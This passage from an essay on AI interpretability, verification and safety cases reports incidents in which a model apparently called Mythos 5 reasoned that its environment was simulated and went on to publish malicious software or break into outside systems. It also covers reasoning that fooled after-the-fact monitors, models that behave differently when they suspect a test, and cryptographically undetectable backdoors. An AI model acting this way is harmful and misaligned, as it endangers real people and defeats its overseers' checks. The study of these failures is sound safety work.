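Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task.

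Anthropic found a similar pattern in the separate incident with the code library. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic paused a replay to ask about real-world effects, the model answered that they were possible up to 88% of the time soon after it had chosen its plan, but almost never by the time it published the malicious software.

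Habit seems to be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This may help explain why 16 statements in a summary had so little effect in AISI's replays, while in Anthropic's a single unmistakable line in the latest output always turned the model away from its original route. In its account of the two October reports, XenoSpectrum also notes that recognising harm early made attacks less common, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun.

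This evidence does not settle whether Mythos 5 believed its own story. AISI had the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and the reasoning and answers could both be unreliable. The replays were also simulations, so if the model suspected that it was in one, it was correct. But the evidence no longer fits the explanation that Mythos 5 simply lacked the facts.

### What the internals added

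Activations might show what a model represents as true when its output cannot be trusted. In the September assessment, Anthropic used two tools for this. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a paragraph meant to describe its content. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word, such as "real", in a large body of text.

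The findings only "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote was sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The autoencoder can produce false statements and the lens only scores single words, so Anthropic takes a finding seriously mainly when both tools support it. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than either tool, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. In this case, researchers learned most from editing the record and running the model again.

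Better tools would be useful because written reasoning can mislead other safeguards too. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the code-library incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. (The company's newer live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behaviour.)

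A lie detector that reads activations might not have done better, because Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. If the bias affects what the model concludes, and not only what it writes, its activations may show no sign of deception. A probe for "this action could harm a real person" seems more promising, since the model could recognise the harm when asked. But the probe would need to work hours into a task, when the model's own recognition of the harm had weakened.

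### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests?

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the problem was. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they looked for the main reason it gave.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
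|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or not allowed.

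But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but recognised it in 45% of cases when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test's purpose. Anthropic's explanation has some support, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

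In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% figure may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour because a model says it is in a simulation. Models also say this in real use. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and in the July incident the claim was false.

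The rates also vary greatly with the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated version of the code-library incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. The rate in AISI's exercises was 1% or less.

This complicates the use of steering, because a general direction for "this is a test" may combine a model's suspicion that its alignment is being tested, which makes it more careful, with its belief that nobody real is involved, which makes it less careful. Suppressing both at once could leave the failure rate unchanged even if each has a large effect. To find out why Opus 5.5 behaved well in AISI's exercises, researchers would have to suppress only the suspicion of an alignment test, check that the model could still do the hacking task, and rerun the 100 exercises.

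## Which limits would remain however good the tools became?

Many of the obstacles described so far come from the tools, and better engineering may remove them. For example, verifiers run out of memory, sparse autoencoders give different features with different seeds, and hardly anyone has tried to predict dangerous conduct from a model's internals. Other limits follow from theorems that apply to every possible tool, although each theorem has assumptions that a real system may not meet. Some people also argue, though they have not proved, that complex systems are too unpredictable to forecast by studying their parts.

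### A logic puzzle inside a network

A verifier's basic task is to determine whether any permitted input produces an unsafe output. For ReLU networks, this problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" can be checked quickly from a short piece of evidence, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

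The 2017 Reluplex paper presented this result, but its proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false".

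Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each variable, the network adds

ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½),

which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. For each clause, it subtracts a penalty. The penalty for the clause above is

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true, the only choice that violates the clause. For the other seven choices it is 0. With n variables, the network's output is therefore n/2 if the input solves the puzzle and less than n/2 for any other input. If the specification treats an output of n/2 as unsafe, proving the network safe means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier that settled every query would solve every such puzzle quickly.

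This network has a single hidden layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same result for deep networks with only four neurons per layer, so the difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs rather than on depth or width. Once someone specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off, only linear constraints remain, which a computer can solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification is fast for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. For the same reason, a large network can be easy to verify if few of its ReLUs can switch within the region of inputs that the specification covers. This may help explain why verifiers can prove properties of very large image classifiers when the pixel changes are tiny.

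### What worst-case hardness allows

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the NP-completeness of neural network verification means no fast method can settle every query. It does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Current tools settle every standard query about the ACAS Xu networks, for example. A verifier can also return "unknown" on hard cases, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify.

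*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make the hard cases of verification easy, although noise does have this effect on the hard cases of the simplex algorithm. The proof starts from logical formulas with m clauses in which either every clause can be true at once or at least a tenth are false whatever values the variables take. It turns each formula into a network whose highest output is at least m/60 above or at least m/60 below the safety threshold, depending on which case holds. Noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight almost never moves the output far enough to change the answer, so verification stays hard if randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

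AI systems that are better at finding proofs would not remove this limit. A single bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety. If every safe network had one, every 3-SAT puzzle without a solution would also have a short proof that it has none, and most computer scientists doubt that.

A stronger limit applies to systems that act repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* also studies networks that receive their own output as their next input. Even with four neurons per layer, such a network can imitate any computer program if its arithmetic is exact. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, so none can decide for every such network whether it will ever reach an unsafe state. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question answerable in principle, but there are usually far too many possible states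 to check.

A proof can still cover all future time for a particular system, as it does for the power-grid battery. Tools that verify neural network controllers usually avoid the problem by checking a fixed number of steps.

### Finding the smallest circuit

The search for circuits has similar limits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons, counting each neuron as one component. The table shows some of the results.

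| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on its own | NP-complete | harder still |
| Find a small group of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | at least as hard |
| Find a small group of neurons whose patching produces a chosen output | NP-complete | at least as hard |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output, plus one neuron whose removal breaks it | fast | unknown |
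| Find neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | fast | unknown |

The first task is harder when the circuit must match the network on all inputs, because checking even one candidate is then a verification problem. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons, or any fixed percentage, of the smallest one. The task remains hard for shallow networks too.

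The fourth task is easy because one can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output becomes wrong. This must happen at some point, since the whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not. The circuit just before that removal is a valid answer, but it may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method for finding circuits works in much the same way. They think this helps explain why published circuits often include unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the original dataset.

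These theorems are about finding the best short explanation. A prediction does not need the smallest circuit, since the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. Size matters because a person has to understand the result. Trained networks may also have some regular structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it.

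### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Worst-case hardness matters more because some people have a reason to build the worst case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's answer when an input contains a secret signal. Anyone with the company's secret key can then get a loan by making a tiny change to the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

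If the bank can only run a model, the company can plant a backdoor in it, whatever kind of model it is, and the bank has no feasible way to find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. For some kinds of model, even if the bank has every weight and all the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor appreciably better than guessing.

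Both results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For the stronger result, these include problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and some modern cryptography also relies on these problems being hard. A fast way to solve them would remove the guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result for two simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, and even unlimited computing power cannot reliably distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. Neither theorem covers an ordinary language model.

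Undetectable backdoors also limit verification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers whose labels never change under small changes to the input, and someone can make backdoored versions that no efficient test can tell apart from the originals. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored versions, because small changes to the input do alter their labels. If the verifier is also efficient, it must certify both kinds at nearly the same rate, so it can certify almost none of the original classifiers.

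The bank could still supply the random numbers used in training, or require a proof that the company trained the model correctly. It could also add random noise to each application, as in randomized smoothing, to mask the secret signal. The bank would need to know roughly how large the signal can be, and too much noise makes the model useless. Further training is less promising, because some of these backdoors survive it.

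The attacker's access matters as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of some training examples. The model must learn the rule for the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker can make those very hard to obtain.

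### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still notice when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
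3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of the given type. For a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models, each on a small sample of inputs labelled with the suspect function's outputs. Most samples contain no input on which the backdoor changes the output, so most of the new models learn the original behaviour. The defender raises an alarm if most of them give a different output from the suspect function on the current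 input.

The defender can also win with realistic computing power if the functions come from a class that can be learned efficiently. But for general programs of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists. Their proof assumes that cryptography can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent versions it came from.

A defence can also examine how a function reached its answer, without any learning. For example, if a decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about random bits and has 1,000 end points, a random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance (about 0.1%) of reaching an end point 20 or more questions deep. But if a backdoor changes the answer for no more than one input in a trillion, the trigger will almost always lead to an end point more than 20 questions deep, because a shallower one would affect too many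 inputs. The defender only has to count the questions, but nobody has found an equally simple signal in a neural network.

### A failure that nobody planted

ARC studied backdoors because they resemble *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can act against its developers' wishes later. Such a system also has a trigger, which is some clue that training is over. But no attacker chose the trigger, and this changes what the theorems imply.

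The impossibility results become less worrying. They rely on precise cryptographic constructions, which ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers unlikely to arise from ordinary training. Moving the coin was enough to expose the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, with no secret key needed. A developer can also record the whole training process, while the bank in the example sees only what the company delivers. Those records might help a defender in much the same way as knowing the attacker's secret key, which would make the trigger easy to detect in ARC's construction.

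A trained network can be unreadable even without cryptography. Defences against backdoors may not work against deceptive systems, because they rely on the trigger being random, and a deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training new models to check the suspect one could also fail, because similar training might make them all deceptive in the same way. ARC therefore sees more promise in defences that look for the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training.

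### Does one have to run the system?

Some critics think that advanced AI systems would be too complex to predict in detail even if nobody were hiding anything. *The limited upside of interpretability* describes some systems as *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no simplified model can predict their detailed future and the only way to learn it is to let them run. An ecosystem's response to an invasive species is like this, whereas astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years. The essay argues that an advanced AI agent in a rich environment will probably be computationally irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour is to run it in an exact copy of that environment. Simple models may still make reliable predictions in new conditions, but only about a few broad features.

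Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion about explanations built up from neurons and circuits. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture what the model does. A short explanation also tends to leave out unusual cases, which include many of the dangerous ones. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found that it responded to different kinds in another dataset. Researchers also spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study pressure systems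 rather than molecules.

Evidence from simplified models supports the concern about unusual cases. But knowing a mechanism helped researchers predict one such case, the effect of "@@" on Claude's line breaks. Tests of probes showed that higher-level methods also have trouble with new conditions.

The argument from irreducibility is an analogy, not a theorem about neural networks. Commenters on the essay point out that AI researchers have large advantages over ecologists and neuroscientists because they can read every activation exactly, copy a network and repeat an experiment with a single change. One commenter objects to dividing systems into reducible and irreducible, because predictability is a matter of degree. Chemists can often predict what happens in new conditions, but ecologists rarely can.

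In the same discussion, the essay's author argues that predictions about an AI system's intentions rest on assumptions drawn from limited data, which are not guaranteed to hold in an unknown environment. The commenter who objected to the division replies that a prediction can be likely to hold in new conditions without a guarantee. Few sciences outside fundamental physics offer guarantees, so their absence does not make interpretability useless. The author's point is still a good reason to test such predictions under many kinds of shift.

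Running the system first to see how it behaves is not always an option, because if the behaviour is catastrophic, the run that reveals it may also cause the catastrophe. A simulated copy of the environment avoids this danger, but a model that detects the simulation may behave differently in it.

Safety may also require much less than a full forecast. Another commenter points out that nobody can say which moves the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but someone who understands roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside a model that checks whether it is still in training, and see the model turn harmful when they change the result of that check. The commenter admits that this is unrealistically optimistic, but the irreducibility argument doesn't rule it out. A third commenter objects that some harms would arise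 from long chains of interaction with the world, and that examining the model alone could not reveal them.

A broad property can be as hard to predict as detailed behaviour. Whether a looped network ever reaches an unsafe state is a yes-or-no question, but no algorithm can answer it for every such network. Engineers can make such questions easier by designing the system to keep the answer simple. Nobody can predict tomorrow's exact grid frequency, but the proof about the battery shows that it will stay within its limits as long as the model of the grid is accurate. *The limited upside of interpretability* recommends restricting which actions an AI system can take. If every payment has to pass through a small program that rejects amounts above £1,000, people can prove without understanding the AI that the system never makes a larger one. They would still not know what it might do with many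 smaller payments.

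## What evidence would justify confidence?

Engineers in dangerous industries usually justify confidence in a system with a *safety case* rather than a single test or proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from that evidence to the claim.

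In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a safety case for a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write the robots' code, and has to consider that the agent might secretly pursue aims of its own. One claim in the case is that the company could take the agent out of service in time. The researchers raise three objections to this claim. Responding takes time even after someone detects a problem, the AI may become more capable while the claim is still in force, and some of its code may already be in robots that customers have bought. Better interpretability might speed up detection, but it wouldn't remove the agent's code from robots already sold.

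Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands, so they would test whether the person who approves the system can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They have designed these tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Three claims and their defeaters

Interpretability and formal verification could support three kinds of claim in a safety case.

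| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | An ordinary input on which the system fails, and which others can try for themselves | The failure only happens when researchers alter the activations, or the behaviour turns out to be harmless |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | Enough tests without a failure on a described mix of inputs, or a rare-event estimate from a method with known errors | The mix of inputs changes, the model recognises tests, or the grader misses failures |
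| No failure exists in a stated region | A proof about the program in use, checked by separate software | The system leaves the region, or the specification or world model is wrong |

The first claim needs the least evidence, and a distribution shift cannot undo it. But a search that finds nothing supports the second claim only if somebody knows how good the search is. Suppose that a grader recognises a share c of all failures. By the rule for tests without failures, n clean tests then show that

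failure rate < 3/(c·n).

The upper bound on the failure rate doubles if the grader detects only half of the failures, and there is no bound for any kind of failure it never detects.

An explanation of a model's internals supports the third claim only if somebody turns it into a proof, as Gross and colleagues did for their one-layer transformers. In larger models, an explanation can help researchers decide where to look for failures, or give them some reason to expect failures to be rare.

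### What a clean result is worth

Often the only evidence is that an audit or a detector found nothing wrong. How much confidence this justifies depends on how often such checks miss a dangerous model.

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A detector catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the detector passes 10 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 safe ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore

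10/(10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%.

Now suppose that a distribution shift cuts the catch rate to 50%. The detector passes 50 dangerous models instead of 10, and the chance becomes

50/(50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%.

The detector's output is the same in both cases, but in the second it lowers the estimated risk by less than half. The value of an alarm is less affected by the lower catch rate. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 67% at the higher catch rate and 53% at the lower one, and either is high enough to justify an investigation.

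Current evidence makes it hard to tell a detector that catches 90% of problems from one that catches 50%. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes several exercises in which its auditors examined models with deliberately introduced problems. An automated audit found the problem in 7 of 10 models whose instructions told them to behave oddly, and identified all four models that had learned bad behaviour in realistic training. In another exercise, a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that engaged in sabotage and cleared the two that did not.

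These are good results from small samples. A method that catches only 47% of dangerous models has a 5% chance of catching four out of four, so a perfect score on four models cannot rule out a catch rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90% requires catching 29 dangerous models in a row. Those 29 would also have to resemble the dangerous models that developers will face.

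### Two detectors with the same blind spot

How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous after every detector passes it. The two detectors make their mistakes independently in the middle row and flag exactly the same models in the last row.

| Detectors | Each catches 90% | Each catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
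| One | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Two, independent mistakes | 0.12% | 3.0% |
| Two, same mistakes | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Software engineers learned long ago to distrust the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers work separately from the same specification, then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, probably because some cases are hard for everyone.

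AI detectors have more obvious reasons to fail together. If two deception probes were both trained on lies that researchers asked for, both may miss lies that arise in other ways. In the code-library incident, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have accepted Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning, and any second monitor that read the same text probably would have too.

The best argument for using interpretability alongside behavioural tests, even when it is no more accurate, is that its mistakes may have different causes. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, values it partly as a "de-correlated signal" in this sense. Developers would need to measure whether the mistakes really are different. For a pair of detectors, the important figure is how many dangerous cases both miss, and a developer cannot calculate that from their separate scores.

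### Requirements for a prediction

Nobody can measure the relevant catch rate, the one under new conditions, until those conditions arrive. Evidence from earlier tests is more convincing if it meets six requirements.

Researchers should record their prediction before they see the new inputs. Lee and colleagues call prediction the strongest form of evaluation because it can show that an explanation is wrong. They add that researchers have to predict a definite quantity, since several explanations of a model's activations may fit the same failure. For example, researchers could predict that a model will refuse fewer than half of a given set of harmful requests once they are translated into Welsh, rather than that it may be less reliable in other languages, which would fit almost any result.

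People other than a method's developers should choose the distribution shift used to test it. The developers know where their method works and may avoid the conditions that break it, even unintentionally. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that it had dealt with eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that success on such a list counts for much only if the list is a "held out test set", containing risks that the company did not prepare for individually. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes a related admission by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outsiders may choose conditions that never occur in use, so the best test would mix expected changes with a few unexpected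 ones.

Researchers should compare every internal method with simpler behavioural ones, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or using its output probabilities. In the bracket experiment, knowing how each model was trained gave better predictions than examining its attention heads did, at least while similar models were available. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a similar view at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team now measures progress by results on "proxy tasks", which stand in for real safety problems. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering was more effective than complicated methods. An internal method that only matches a behavioural one may still be worth having, but its supporters should show that it catches different failures.

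Developers also need to know how many real failures a method misses. Results on planted failures may be too optimistic. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz points out that the company had noticed none of the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted the search.

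Evaluators can estimate a miss rate without knowing the total number of failures. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, suppose one search of the records finds 20 failures, a separate search finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first search found two thirds of the failures on the second list, which suggests that its 20 are about two thirds of a total of 30. The searches found 25 between them, so they missed about five. If both searches tend to miss the same failures, the estimate will be too low.

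The explanation should come with an account of what it leaves out. Barrett and colleagues accept that every explanation simplifies, but want the people responsible to identify each simplification and argue that it is accurate enough for the decision. They also want a register of what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. The omissions can be very large. Amodei reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the list about 3% complete. Such a list might be enough for a detector of one known danger, but the gaps in it are another reason to doubt a finding that a model has no feature for deception.

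Finally, developers should repeat the tests after every update, because even a different random seed can change how a network handles new inputs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain for a system's whole life. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had not fully repeated its audit exercises with its newest tools or with test models based on its most capable models. Tests can also go out of date. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident about an internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

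Meeting all six would be expensive, and a small developer might manage it only for a few dangerous behaviours. Even then, it would only improve the estimate of the catch rate under the kinds of shift that were tested.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

In large airliners, each kind of failure that could be catastrophic should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this target on the accident record at the time. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems had caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore permitted one catastrophic system failure per ten million flight hours and divided that rate among the 100 kinds of failure they assumed an airliner might have.

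In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing cannot show that software meets such a target. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and confidence of 95% would take three times as long. They also looked at the problem from the other direction. Suppose that, before testing, an engineer regards every failure rate as equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next t hours without one is

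n/(n + t).

Without strong prior reasons for confidence, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of surviving a thousand more. After a million hours without failure, its chance of surviving a billion is only 0.1%. Engineers can justify better odds if they start with strong reasons for confidence, but those reasons must come from evidence other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence could show that software meets the reliability target.

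Aviation regulators require a demanding, well-documented development process for software rather than a measured failure rate, and the requirements are stricter where a failure would do more harm. Developers may replace some tests with formal proofs. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so important systems have backups, sometimes with a different design to avoid shared faults. Airliners have become extremely safe under these rules, although years of service and careful accident investigations have also contributed.

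Much of this is hard to apply to a large language model. Nobody writes its weights line by line, so an inspector cannot trace each one to a requirement. A new version may also replace the model within months. Barrett and colleagues note that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's level requires a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

European regulators have started with narrower systems. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Under this guidance, developers should define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, estimate how well performance will carry over to new data, test robustness and monitor whether the system stays within its domain. They should also provide explanations that users and investigators can understand. The guidance excludes systems that go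 on learning in service, so the model does not change through learning after approval. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on formal rules based on this approach. The approach is a fairly good fit for a system that recognises runways, but an AI agent that accepts any request has no comparable operating domain.

### How far to rely on interpretability

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI and would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years, but he feared that very powerful AI would arrive first. He wrote that relying on a model's behaviour is a bit like finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The case for examining a model's internals is that a deceptive model can give testers whatever answers they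 want to hear.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to find this argument convincing. He now thinks people who make it hold behavioural tests to a high standard while overlooking equally serious problems with interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors even without any deception by the model, and he doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He therefore expects interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several, and would probably try monitoring models' written reasoning first. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

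The two positions partly concern different standards. If "most" means catching 60% of dangerous models, a clean result would leave a 4.5% chance of danger, using the numbers from the earlier example. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A detector that caught 99.9% of dangerous models would leave a chance of about 0.01%, but showing such a catch rate by testing would take about 3,000 dangerous models in a row without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini's argument therefore applies here too, because tests alone could hardly prove that a detector was that good, even if it were. Amodei's goal may be achievable without coming near that standard.

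Both men have since changed their emphasis. By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to methods that visibly help with current problems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and again argued for a portfolio of methods. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) reverses his earlier opposition to a pause, according to Ball. He told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "we need to slow down", which is consistent with his fear in 2025 that interpretability would not be ready in time. His company's date for reliable detection is now weeks away, or a year away if he meant the end of 2027, and its own assessments give no sign that the tools are close.

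### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability, and its risk reports show how much weight it gives interpretability in a real decision. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own.

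The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses interpretability as supporting evidence. Researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model's internals. Anthropic considers it likely, but not certain, that this work would have revealed a harmful goal that was active in many situations. It does not consider this likely for a goal that was active only in situations nobody studied, which is the case that matters most for distribution shift. It also says that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw firm conclusions from them alone.

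Most of the argument therefore rests on other evidence. Opus 4.6 made careless mistakes, such as accidentally deleting files, which suggests it could not have hidden a goal through a long series of tests without slipping up. When researchers told it to carry out a secret side task while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Researchers also tested whether it could misbehave too rarely for anyone to catch it, but the test gave no useful result because they had not managed to get the model to do its best.

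METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted report on the same model's potential for sabotage (METR, 2026). Its review lists the interpretability work as one input to a single claim, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. The reviewers thought the unredacted report generally presented its evidence clearly.

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and applied the higher rating to February as well. Mowshowitz's account shows that much of the August argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic notes that several other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence for it comes mainly from tests in which models reasoned poorly without writing anything down, or failed to conceal their actions. These tests share a weakness, because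 a model that could hide its abilities in one could probably do so in the others.

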